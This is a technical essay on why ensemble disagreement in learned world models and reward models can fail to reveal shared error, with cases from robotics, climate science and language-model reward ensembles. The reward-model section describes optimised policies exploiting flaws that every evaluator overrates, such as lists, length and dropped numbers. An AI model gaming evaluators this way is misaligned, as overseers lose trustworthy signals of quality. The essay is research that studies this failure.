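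A short horizon reduces the error, but it doesn't ensure that spread reflects what error remains. RWM-U's spread was far too small even at one step, and ECMWF's spread matches its error better at six days ahead than at one. Short rollouts also leave out the distant future, which MBPO and Dreamer cover with a separate learned estimate of later reward. If that estimate is too high for a dangerous state, the ensemble members can agree perfectly on how to reach it, and their spread will give no warning.

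Replanning helps least when an action commits the agent to an outcome. For example, a robot moving at 3 m/s that can slow down by 1.5 m/s every second needs 2 seconds and 3 m to stop. If it replans ten times a second, the warning has to hold at least 20 steps ahead, because a later warning would not leave enough time to prevent a collision.

On a wet floor with half the grip of a dry one, the robot needs 4 seconds (40 steps) and 6 m to stop. If it plans for a dry floor and starts braking 4 m from a wall, it will notice the difference almost at once but still hit the wall. The warning has to come at least 2 m earlier, from a prediction of how the robot will brake on a floor where it has not yet braked.

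## When do all the models agree and turn out wrong?

On the wet floor, all the robot's models make the same mistake, so measuring their disagreement doesn't reveal it. The more strongly the models' errors are correlated, the more of the error stays hidden.

### The error that spread leaves out

The error of member $m$ has a part $c$ that all the members share and a part $d_m$ of its own:

$$e_m = c + d_m$$

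As with the mistakes of a shared trunk, $c$ cancels out of the spread, which therefore estimates only the size of the individual parts.

Suppose that the errors average zero, that each has variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two have correlation $r$. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\bar\mu)^2\big]=\frac{1+(M-1)r}{M}\,\sigma^2$$

Lindenberg, Nordqvist and Lindahl (2020) use this formula in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* to show when averaging several models pays off. Only the individual parts contribute to the ensemble variance, so its expected value is $(1-r)\sigma^2$. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

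$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\bar\mu)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}=\frac{1+(M-1)r}{M(1-r)}=\frac{r}{1-r}+\frac1M$$

| Correlation $r$ | Ratio, 5 members | Error as a multiple of spread | Ratio, 50 members | Error as a multiple of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.02 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.02 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 3.0 | 9.02 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 99.2 | 10.0 | 99.02 | 10.0 |

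A correlation of 0.5 gives 1.2, the ideal value for five members. Errors are correlated even in a perfect ensemble because every member's error is its distance from the same outcome. If the outcome is unusually high, all the members come out too low. In a perfect ensemble the outcome varies as much as a member does, so it accounts for half the variance of each error.

At a correlation of 0.9, the error is about three times the spread. Adding members barely helps, because the number of members affects only the term $1/M$. Going from five members to fifty takes ten times the computation, but it lowers the ratio only from 9.2 to 9.02 and reduces the error itself by about 1%. From the one-step ratios that Singh measured on the walking robot, the formula gives a correlation of roughly 0.7 for independent members, 0.9 for members with a shared trunk, and over 0.99 for the released model.

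An average correlation can also hide the cases that matter most. In the braking example, the squared error on the wet floor is 26 times the ensemble variance, which implies a correlation of about 0.96. Suppose the ensemble has the ideal ratio of 1.20 on dry floors, has the same spread on both floors, and meets a wet floor in one test out of a thousand. The overall ratio would then be 1.22, an increase too small to notice.

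### What the members have in common

A 2018 post on the climate science site RealClimate describes two ways in which agreement can mislead. Two models may really be the same model, so the second adds nothing, or they may have been developed independently but share a false assumption about the world. World models in an ensemble usually have both problems, since they are copies of one design trained on the same recordings.

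| What the members share | How they all go wrong | What might make them differ |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No recording includes a wet floor | Recordings from other places |
| Architecture | Every rollout drifts back to familiar states, as Berger and colleagues found in Dreamer | A different type of model |
| A missing variable | No sensor measures grip | A new sensor |
| An outdated world | The brakes have worn since the recordings | Recent data |

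Training each member from a different random start changes none of these. The remedies in the last column help only if they remove the error altogether or if only some members get them.

Shared error may also explain why, in the tests by Vakalis, disagreement was worse at ranking errors away from the training data. Its correlation with error was 0.68 in the situations that a trained policy visits, but only 0.03 when the agent acted at random. The models may share more of their error when the agent acts at random, but the correlation would also be low if their disagreement hardly varied.

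### How many climate models are there?

Climate scientists have had to study shared error closely because they can't check their projections for 2050 until then. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), Kuma and colleagues traced the ancestry of 167 climate models from 38 centres and sorted them into 14 families. The three largest families make up about 70% of the latest international collection of models, up from 52% of the previous one, so the newer collection is less diverse than its size suggests.

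Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models an earlier collection of 24 was worth. They compared the models with observations from 1979 to 1999 for 35 quantities, such as rainfall and cloud cover. For each model they mapped the errors, then correlated the maps between models. The average correlation between pairs was roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity. One of their two methods then computes

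$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations. The result is 24 if all the maps are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. By this method, the 24 models counted as three or four.

A perfect ensemble would have about the same effective number of models. If every pair has the same correlation $r$, the formula reduces to $M/(1+(M-1)r^2)$. With 24 models and the ideal correlation of 0.5, this is 3.6. A low effective number means that averaging the models removes little error, but it doesn't by itself mean that their spread is too small.

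Pennell and Reichler found better evidence of a problem when they removed the average error map from each model's map before counting. The count rose only to about 7.5, or 9 by their other method, while a perfect ensemble would score close to 23, given maps with enough independent locations. Nine pairs of models were significantly alike, and each pair came from the same centre or shared code, but the similarities also went beyond these pairs. A 25th model of the same kind would have added 1% to 1.5% more information, compared with 4.2% for an independent one. Part of the shortfall may be chance, because two unrelated smooth maps can look alike, and smooth quantities such as upper-air temperature did give the lowest counts.

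If the correlation were known, correcting the spread would be easy. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (Jewson and Hawkins, 2009) treats the models' predictions as correlated draws from the distribution of possible future climates, and shows that the ensemble variance should be divided by $1-r$. Here $r$ is the correlation between the predictions, not their errors, so its ideal value is 0. The correction doubles the variance when $r$ is 0.5 and multiplies it by 100 when $r$ is 0.99. Jewson and Hawkins tried values from 0 to 0.75 on temperature predictions for the UK, but said the real value might be as high as 0.99 and was "effectively impossible" to estimate at the time.

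The difficulty is a lack of tests. Jewson and Hawkins suggest tuning every model only on data up to 1980, then up to 1985, and so on to 2005, and running each version forward to 2010. For predictions 15 years ahead, this gives just four comparisons with reality. A robot's developers can run more tests. They can leave out all the recordings from one type of floor, train the ensemble on the rest, and measure how strongly the models' errors are correlated on the missing floor, then repeat this for heavy loads or worn tyres. But the results apply only to the kinds of change they thought to test.

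Another option is to keep only the most accurate models, but this helps only if past accuracy is relevant to the prediction being made. According to RealClimate, the UN climate panel's fifth assessment selected models in only one case, Arctic sea ice, where the trend clearly depends on how much ice a model starts with. Other researchers have found it surprisingly hard to establish such a clear link elsewhere. Similarly, a robot's developers can't tell which model is best on wet floors by testing them all on dry ones.

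### When agreement counts as evidence

In *When Climate Models Agree*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2011) asked whether agreement among climate models shows that a prediction is likely to be true, that scientists should be significantly more confident in it, or that their claim to have evidence for it is more secure. She concluded that, for interesting predictions about future climate, agreement among the models of the day established none of these.

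If all the models give the same answer to a question and at least one of them is right, that answer must be right. But this argument is useful only if we can establish that one of the models is right without relying on their agreement.

How far we can trust the models' agreement depends on how likely they are to agree when they are wrong. Suppose five models each judge correctly, 95% of the time, whether an action is safe. If their mistakes are independent, all five will be wrong in about one in 2.5 million of the cases where they agree. Now suppose that in 1% of situations something has changed that none of them can detect, and all five are wrong together. Their agreement is then wrong about 1.3% of the time. Using ten models instead of five raises this figure slightly, to 1.7%, because ten models agree less often when nothing has changed.

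Dethier later describes Parker's view as the apparent consensus, but argues that the reliance on agreement is the problem, rather than the models. If so, other ways of using the same models should be more informative. A robot, for example, could compare its models' predictions with what happens next instead of with one another.

### A car that went faster than its models expected

Cao and Bansal (2026) tested both approaches in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a DreamerV3-type world model on 1,500 recorded drives of a simulated car among obstacles, with an image of the scene at each step. They then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the recordings, and tested several safety filters meant to prevent collisions. One filter, UNISafe, treats a state as unsafe when ensemble disagreement exceeds a limit.

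In the run that Cao and Bansal describe in detail, the car entered the patch at step 10. The disagreement score didn't change significantly and stayed below the limit until the car hit an obstacle. They also mapped the score across the car's positions and headings, and found no noticeable difference between the inside and the outside of the patch. This map is stronger evidence than the single collision because it shows that the low score wasn't due to the particular route the car took.

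Another filter, ACoFi, failed for a related reason. It becomes more cautious when its safety estimates are inconsistent from one step to the next. But it had learned those estimates inside the same wrong model, so they remained consistent, and its score stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up.

### Did the input reveal the change?

Each model in the ensemble computes its prediction from the input, so the spread of their predictions is also a function of that input. If a slippery floor and a dry floor produce the same input, the spread must be the same on both, no matter how many models there are or how disagreement is measured.

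Cao and Bansal describe the patch only as a change in speed, and the uniform map suggests that the images didn't show it. The car's models therefore probably had no evidence of the patch before the car reached it, so no ensemble could have been expected to disagree at that point.

Once the car was on the patch, successive images showed the change, because the car covered 1.5 times the expected distance between them. The model keeps a summary of past images, so its members could in principle have reacted. But they hadn't learned in training that the car might suddenly speed up, and disagreement about the next step doesn't measure whether the last prediction was right.

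The models might have agreed even if the patch had been visible. If the floor's appearance never mattered in the recordings, they may have learned to ignore it, and would agree as readily on a shiny floor as on a dull one. Disagreement has a good chance of warning of danger only when the input looks unfamiliar in a way that affects the models' predictions.

### A tomato, a dustpan and old images

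Cao and Bansal's test on a real robot arm fits this account. The arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded movements, half of which had originally failed, and counted how many failures each filter prevented. There were 480 runs in three conditions:

- In ordinary conditions, all the filters prevented a substantial number of failures.
- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe still prevented many failures. The jerk was an unusual action, and the action is part of the models' input.
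- When the model received images that were ten steps old, or about two thirds of a second, disagreement often stayed low. Cao and Bansal suggest that the old images still looked familiar, even though they no longer matched the scene.

In this last condition, the best of the existing filters prevented half as many failures as the new method that Cao and Bansal propose.

The same kind of alarm that stayed silent before a collision in one task went off too often in another. In this second task, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal disturbed the model by changing the length of its time step or delaying its images. Under these disturbances, UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters, but it raised the alarm so often that the arm frequently stalled without finishing. The task involves more varied movements and contact between objects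 than driving does, which may have made the members disagree more.

### Watching for errors as they happen

The new method compares each prediction with the next observation. At every step, the world model predicts a latent state $\hat z_t$, and the robot then infers a latent state $z_t$ from the new image. The distance between them is the observed error:

$$e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert$$

The filter uses adaptive conformal inference to estimate, from recent errors, how far off the next prediction might be. It then searches within that distance of the prediction for the state with the lowest safety value, and takes over if that value is too low. The observed error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery patch, so the filter became more cautious and steered the car away from the obstacle.

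In the vase task, this method had the fewest failures when nobody disturbed the model. With disturbances, it finished the task more often than any other filter and failed much less often than the filters that don't use disagreement. It takes about 40 milliseconds per step on a fast graphics card, compared with 17 for UNISafe, but 40 was still quick enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second.

An observed error is direct evidence that the model is wrong, whatever the cause, so it can reveal an error that all the members share. But the robot uses another learned network to infer $z_t$, partly from the prediction $\hat z_t$. If that network relies too heavily on the prediction, the measured error will be too small.

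Cao and Bansal acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the method can respond only after a prediction has failed and gives no formal guarantee of safety. This works when a harmless error comes before a harmful one, as when the car speeds up some distance from an obstacle. The response comes too late for the robot that starts braking 4 m from a wall on a wet floor, because the first error is the accident.

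### Guarantees that need a true model

A warning before the first error has to come from a model that already allows for the danger. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, illustrate this with a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct. Nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates of the chance of harm, the correct member may be outvoted. If it adopts the highest estimate instead, it can't underestimate the danger:

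$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\;\le\;\max_i P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory } i)$$

This holds because the true theory is one of those on the right-hand side. In practice a committee would have to leave out absurd theories, so Bengio and colleagues keep only those that remain plausible given the data. Their bound then holds with a chosen probability, provided the true theory started with a probability above zero.

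Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply similar reasoning to an agent that plans. The agent assigns a probability to each of a very large set of world models and updates these probabilities as it observes. It takes the most probable models, enough to cover a share $\beta$ of the total probability, and chooses the policy whose worst result among them is best. If every option could go as badly as possible, it hands the decision to a mentor, such as a person.

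Consider some catastrophe $E$ that has never happened. For each such event, the set contains a model that matches the real world exactly until $E$ occurs and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Since $E$ hasn't happened, no observation can count against this model without counting equally against the true one. It therefore stays plausible, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps consulting it. Cohen and Hutter prove that

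$$P(\text{the agent itself causes } E \text{ for the first time})\;\le\;\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

where $w_E$ is the probability that this model had at the start. The designers don't need to know what $E$ is. But if $w_E$ is 0.00001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999999, so the agent has to consult models covering all but a ten-millionth of its total belief.

Training an ordinary ensemble of five networks on recordings without accidents selects for models that fit the recordings, but it is very unlikely to produce one that fits them perfectly and then predicts disaster.

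### How far can an agent meet the condition?

Cohen and Hutter make it plausible that the true model is in the set by making the set enormous, but this also means that nobody can run the agent except with very simple sets of models. A smaller set makes the computation feasible, but then it is doubtful that the set contains the true model.

Bengio and colleagues tested their bound in a game where the assumption holds by design. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, whose rewards depend on a hidden pattern of ten zeros and ones. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion. The agent can consider every possible pattern because there are only 1,024. A parameter $\alpha$ sets how plausible a theory must be for the agent to consult it. If all the patterns start out equally probable, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005.

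The agent rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to zero, so it caused few explosions but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and often caused explosions. In between, it did about as well as an agent that averages over the theories, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. At large values of $\alpha$, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. So even when the true theory is in the set, the guarantee may require too much caution to be useful.

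If the true theory is missing from the candidates, more data can't restore the guarantee. With independent observations, Bengio and colleagues note, belief settles on the theories that match the observations most closely. Those theories may still underestimate the probability of harm. For example, a theory of braking that fits a thousand dry floors will match the data best but be wrong about a wet floor. Bengio and colleagues list finding bounds that require only partial theories as an open problem. A partial theory might describe just one way an action could go wrong, so such bounds would avoid the need for a single correct model of everything.

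Engineers can build such a partial theory for a hazard they can name. The highest estimate is safe as long as at least one model rates the danger of the proposed action at least as high as it really is. Suppose the robot's developers add a sixth model that assumes 80% of normal grip, with stopping distance inversely proportional to grip. Scaling the ensemble's mean stopping distances this way gives about 2.1 m for action A, which is past the barrier at 2.0 m, and 1.5 m for B. A robot that acts on its most pessimistic prediction now rejects A and accepts B.

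A robot that uses spread would still accept A. The sixth prediction raises A's spread from 0.08 m to only 0.19 m, just below the 0.2 m limit, because the other five still agree. The guarantee applies to the worst prediction, but the other five reduce that prediction's effect on the spread.

The developers also have to decide how much grip the sixth model should assume. If the real floor has less grip than that, all six models can again be wrong together. If the developers assume half the normal grip to be safe, the sixth model predicts 3.4 m for A and 2.4 m for B, and the robot rejects both.

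## What changes when a planner searches for the best action?

A planner compares the predicted results of many actions and takes the one that looks best. An action can look best because it is good or because the model overestimates it, so the search tends to find overestimates. Ordinary tests of an ensemble don't involve this selection, so an ensemble can pass them and still mislead a planner.

### The best prediction is usually too good

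Suppose a planner compares $N$ actions with the same true value $v$. The ensemble predicts $v+\varepsilon_i$ for action $i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Every member makes the same errors, so the members agree about every action. Overestimates and underestimates are equally common, but the planner picks the action with the largest $\varepsilon_i$.

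All $N$ errors lie below $z\sigma$ with probability $\Phi(z)^N$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that one standard normal draw lies below $z$. Differentiating gives the distribution of the largest error, and its average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \varepsilon_i\big]=m_N\,\sigma\qquad\text{with}\qquad m_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The last column of the table assumes a 95% interval that reaches $1.96\sigma$ to either side of the prediction.

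| Candidates | Average overestimate of the chosen action | Chance that its true value lies below the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 7% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 22% |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 72% |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | almost 100% |

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased. The intervals in the table have the right coverage for an action picked at random and fail for the chosen action only because the planner chose it. Calibration measured on ordinary actions may therefore not hold for planned ones, even if nothing else changes.

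Real actions differ in value, which makes the effect smaller. If the true values also vary normally, with standard deviation $\sigma_v$, the chosen action's average overestimate and its real advantage over an average action are

$$\frac{m_N\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma_v^2}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{m_N\,\sigma_v^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma_v^2}}$$

Both grow with $N$. If $\sigma_v=\sigma$, half of the chosen action's apparent advantage is real, however many candidates the planner compares. So in this simple case, more search still finds better actions, but their actual values fall short of the predicted ones by a growing amount.

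### How more search can make the result worse

More search can do harm if the errors are larger for some actions than for others. Suppose a planner considers equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar actions. Each familiar action is worth 10, estimated with an error of standard deviation 1, and each unfamiliar action is worth 7, estimated with an error of standard deviation 3.

| Candidates of each kind | Best familiar prediction | Best unfamiliar prediction | Real value of the usual choice |
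|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.8 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 10 or 7, about equally often |
| 50 | 12.2 | 13.7 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 13.2 | 16.7 | 7 |

A penalty on spread can solve this problem if the members disagree more where their errors are larger. If the spread is 1 for familiar actions and 3 for unfamiliar ones, subtracting twice the spread would usually keep the planner on familiar actions, even with 1,000 actions of each kind. But if the members share the same errors, the spread is small for both kinds and the penalty has no effect.

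Most ensembles have both shared and individual errors. Suppose a limit on spread works so well that the members' individual errors never add more than $L$ to an action's predicted value, while the shared error has standard deviation $\sigma$. With equal true values, the chosen action's average overestimate is still at least $m_N\sigma$. At most $L$ of it comes from individual errors, so the shared part makes up at least

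$$1-\frac{L}{m_N\,\sigma}$$

of the total. With $L=\sigma$, this is 35% for 10 candidates, 56% for 50 and 69% for 1,000. Without the limit, normally distributed errors of both kinds would grow in the same ratio as the search widened. The limit makes the total smaller, but stronger search then raises the proportion that disagreement can't reveal.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no other calculation on the members' predictions can recover the error they share. If every member gives an action a value of 8, the true value may be 8, or it may be 5 with a shared overestimate of 3. The predictions are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

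A planner may also find ways to change an action without changing the disagreement. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, studied ensembles of networks that estimate an action's long-term value. If these estimates rise and fall together as the action changes in some direction, their disagreement stays low in that direction. On one hopper dataset, the agent needed 500 networks to learn stably. Training the networks to respond differently to changes in the action reduced the number needed to as little as a tenth.

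Geometry suggests that the problem is worse for long plans. The slopes of five ensemble members' value estimates can differ from their average in at most four independent directions. A plan of 25 actions with two numbers each has 50 dimensions, so there are at least 46 independent directions in which a small change to the plan leaves the disagreement about its value nearly unchanged. A planner that adjusts the plan to raise its predicted value can move it in any of these directions.

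### Plans that fool the model

Researchers call this failure "model exploitation." A planner can find harmful mispredictions on its own, although an adversary can also cause them by deliberately manipulating the model's inputs.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversal: the world model ranks one policy above another, while the real world ranks them the other way round. It proves that such a pair exists for practically any imperfect model if the agent can vary its policy continuously. The reversal may be tiny, though, and the planner may never find it. A second result bounds its size. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's predicted distribution is never more than $\delta$ from the true one, no reversal exceeds $\varepsilon$ in both rankings as long as

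$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count towards the return. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the guarantee covers 11 steps.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a longer search ruins a plan. In one task, called Wall, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The planner searches much as PETS does, drawing 300 action sequences in each round and favouring those whose predicted outcome is closest to an image of the goal. The researchers executed the current plan after every round on 148 problems. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, even as the model's predicted results kept improving. With 60 rounds, the success rate was 28%.

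This doesn't happen in every case. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14–68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

The failures on Wall were traced to a fault in the training data. The stored positions showed the agent moving only half as far as it did in the images. The model learned this error, which its ordinary validation test did not reveal, and the planner exploited it by choosing actions that were too large. Training the model further on corrected positions raised the success rate from 39% to 82%.

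They also tried penalising disagreement among five predictors, which raised the success rate to 61%, about half of the possible gain. The five presumably learned from the same faulty positions, so they would have shared much of the error. A check that uses only one world model did better, at 76%. A small extra network infers the action that would connect each pair of consecutive predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match. An action that is too large for its predicted effect fails this check even if every predictor makes the same mistake. But the check didn't significantly help on the six combinations that rarely lost a solved problem, and it lowered the success rate on some of them.

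### Reliable on recordings, unreliable on plans

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that reliability depends on where the actions come from. The researchers took one fixed world model of a four-legged robot in a maze and gave it eight candidate actions at each of 300 states. They reset the simulator to the same state before executing each candidate. The distances below are squared distances from the current goal in the model's internal representation.

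| Source of candidates | Rank correlation, predicted and real distance | Average underestimate of the distance | Real distance after the model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 0.41 | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| Long search inside the model | −0.03 | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Network trained to suggest actions for the goal | 0.28 | 1.2 | 23.0 |

The model ranked recorded actions fairly well but searched actions no better than chance. Part of this drop would occur with any imperfect model, because a search leaves only candidates with similar, very good predictions. But the underestimate was also nine times as large for searched actions as for recorded ones. The search still ended closer to the goal than the best-looking recorded action did, but a test on the recordings would have been a poor guide to how far to trust its result. The suggested actions did slightly better than the search, probably because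 they aimed at the goal while staying close to what the model had learned.

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons a planner can fail. Either the search never tried a good action, or the model overrated a bad one. Overrating was the main cause in Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The planner's score distinguished successes from failures 94% of the time when computed from the real outcome, but only 54% of the time when computed from the predicted outcome, where chance is 50%. Averaging 30 similar demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks. Using the model to choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87.

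In PushT, where the agent pushes a block to a target, the search usually caused the failures. In 17 of 20 failures, the model would have scored a known solution above every recorded candidate. A search four times as large improved real outcomes only in settings like this one. Jia and colleagues put Wall in the same group, although Tian and colleagues found that longer searches did harm there. The two teams may have used differently trained models, and the model clearly matters, because most failures became cases of overrating when Jia and colleagues reduced only the numerical precision of the PushT models.

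Neither study measured the spread of an ensemble on planned actions. Lu and colleagues found weaker correlations on half-cheetah's planned states, which suggests that spread can suffer in the same way. A developer could test this by running the planner at its usual strength in a simulator, executing its chosen actions, and comparing spread with error on those actions alone. They would have to repeat the test after any change to the planner, because a stronger search selects different errors from the same ensemble.

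### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models have tested ensembles against the same kind of search. A reward model scores an answer by how likely people are to prefer it. Developers can generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, or train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Both methods favor answers that the reward model overrates as well as answers that are good.

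Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, repeating the final training five times from each of five pretraining runs. The 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, with a standard deviation of roughly one percentage point. They disagreed much more on answers optimised for one of them, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

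Ensembles of reward models did better than a single reward model at choosing the best of several summaries. A larger reward model rated the chosen summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five runs. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their average generally worked about as well as using the average alone, so most of the benefit came from averaging.

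Some flaws survived training against an ensemble because every member scored them highly. After this training, about half of the answers in a dialogue task contained lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and they left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy, which avoided the risk of getting them wrong.

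Afrin and Shihab later found similar results when they tested every combination of five reward models on maths problems, picking the best-scoring of up to 32 answers. The full ensemble overestimated the chosen answer much less than single models did, but it chose correct answers only about three percentage points more often. No rule for combining the scores, including a penalty on disagreement, chose clearly better answers than the plain average. The language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, which left little room for improvement. In a separate test, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

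### When perfect predictions make an agent fail

Uncertainty penalties improved many offline agents. A natural explanation is that the penalties steered the agents away from the model's errors. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. The model then had no errors, and every penalty based on its uncertainty fell to zero. The table shows scores for MOBILE, which uses such a penalty, and for RAVL, Sims and colleagues' proposed remedy. An expert scores 100.

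| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

The cause is these methods' short rollouts. Suppose every rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts ten steps. The agent can reach some states only on the tenth step, so it never sees what follows them. It must still estimate their long-term value to judge the actions that lead there, but no experience corrects that estimate. If the estimate is too high, the agent learns to head for those states, and the overestimate spreads to earlier ones. This is the same selection effect, but the errors are in the value estimates instead of the world model.

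Two results support this account. The value estimates grew so large that only rewards of around 100 million per step could have justified them, but rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10. In a simple two-dimensional task with the true dynamics, inserting correct values at 0.4% of the states prevented the failure.

Uncertainty penalties probably helped by accident, because they discourage the agent from going to states at the edge of its reach. Those states tend to lie far from the recordings, where the world models also disagree more. Part of the benefit of the penalties in MOPO and similar methods may therefore have had little to do with model error. This could also help explain why, on the half-cheetah jumping task, a penalty equal to the true model error did no better than MOPO's rough substitute.

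The size of that part depends on the task. Half-cheetah lost much less than the other bodies under the true dynamics, and Sims and colleagues note that the learned models on these benchmarks are very accurate, so model errors may matter more elsewhere. The problem also doesn't arise for a planner like PETS, which adds up predicted rewards without learning a value for the state where the rollout ends. RAVL still trains an ensemble of value estimates and uses the lowest, which lowers the value of states where the estimates disagree.

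## Is an action with an uncertain outcome a dangerous one?

Even if an ensemble's spread matched its error everywhere, including for the actions that a planner picks, the agent would know which of its predictions were unreliable but not which actions could do harm. A robot may be unable to predict where a harmless rolling ball will stop, yet predict exactly how it will be damaged if it drives into a wall.

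### Four combinations of uncertainty and harm

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| High uncertainty | A two-armed robot tries to grab a cable and gives up | The robot fumbles a plug and drops the cable |
| Low uncertainty | The robot's grippers are empty, so it can't drop anything | A mobile robot drives straight at an obstacle that it can see |

The two-armed robot example comes from *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which tracks a world model's uncertainty. A rule that rejects high uncertainty would correctly stop the robot when it fumbles the plug and let it continue when its grippers are empty. But the rule would also stop the harmless attempts to grab a cable and let the mobile robot hit the obstacle.

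Models can agree on the outcome of a harmful action for two reasons. On the wet floor, they all make the same wrong prediction. When a robot drives at an obstacle in plain view, they all correctly predict the collision, so spread and error are both close to zero. More accurate models would only agree more closely. The agent can avoid this collision by checking the predicted outcome, which a rule based on spread alone ignores.

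A short calculation shows how spread relates to danger. Suppose harm occurs when some quantity exceeds a limit $b$, as when a robot's stopping distance exceeds the distance to a barrier. If the ensemble is calibrated and its prediction is a normal distribution with mean $\bar\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, then

$$P(\text{harm}) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-\bar\mu}{s}\right)$$

The table gives this probability for a barrier 2.0 m away.

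| Mean predicted stop | Spread 0.1 m | Spread 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | almost 0 | 16% |
| 2.2 m | 98% | 66% |

A larger spread makes the 1.5 m stop more dangerous, because its mean is short of the barrier, and the 2.2 m stop less dangerous, because its mean is past it. Spread is therefore a sign of danger only while the mean prediction is on the safe side of the limit. If two plans will both probably end past the barrier, a penalty on spread favours the plan that is more certain to end there.

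### A penalty on disagreement that didn't prevent collisions

*Learning from World Feedback*, a workshop paper by Zhaohui Wang from July 2026, directly tests whether avoiding disagreement keeps a robot safe. A simulated robot has to reach a goal in a 10 m by 10 m arena with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. The robot senses them with lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest object along each of 32 beams but doesn't directly show how the obstacles are moving.

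The planner compares 50 candidate action sequences of ten steps each. It picks the one with the lowest cost, which is mainly the distance left to the goal plus $\lambda$ times a risk term. Wang kept the world model and the planner fixed and tried four risk terms:

- disagreement, the spread of the predicted states averaged over the rollout
- a collision predictor, a small network that learned from about 50,000 past steps whether the next step would end in a crash
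- time to collision, the number of steps before the rollout comes within 0.4 m of an obstacle
- clearance, the smallest distance to any obstacle along the rollout

The table shows the percentage of 200 episodes that ended in a collision. The last column gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a signal indicates more risk in a randomly chosen collision state than in a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

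| Risk term | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 26 | 30 | 34 | 0.60 |
| Collision predictor | 26 | 16 | 14 | 0.97 |
| Time to collision | 26 | 12 | 11 | not given |
| Clearance | 26 | 4 | 1 | 1.00 |

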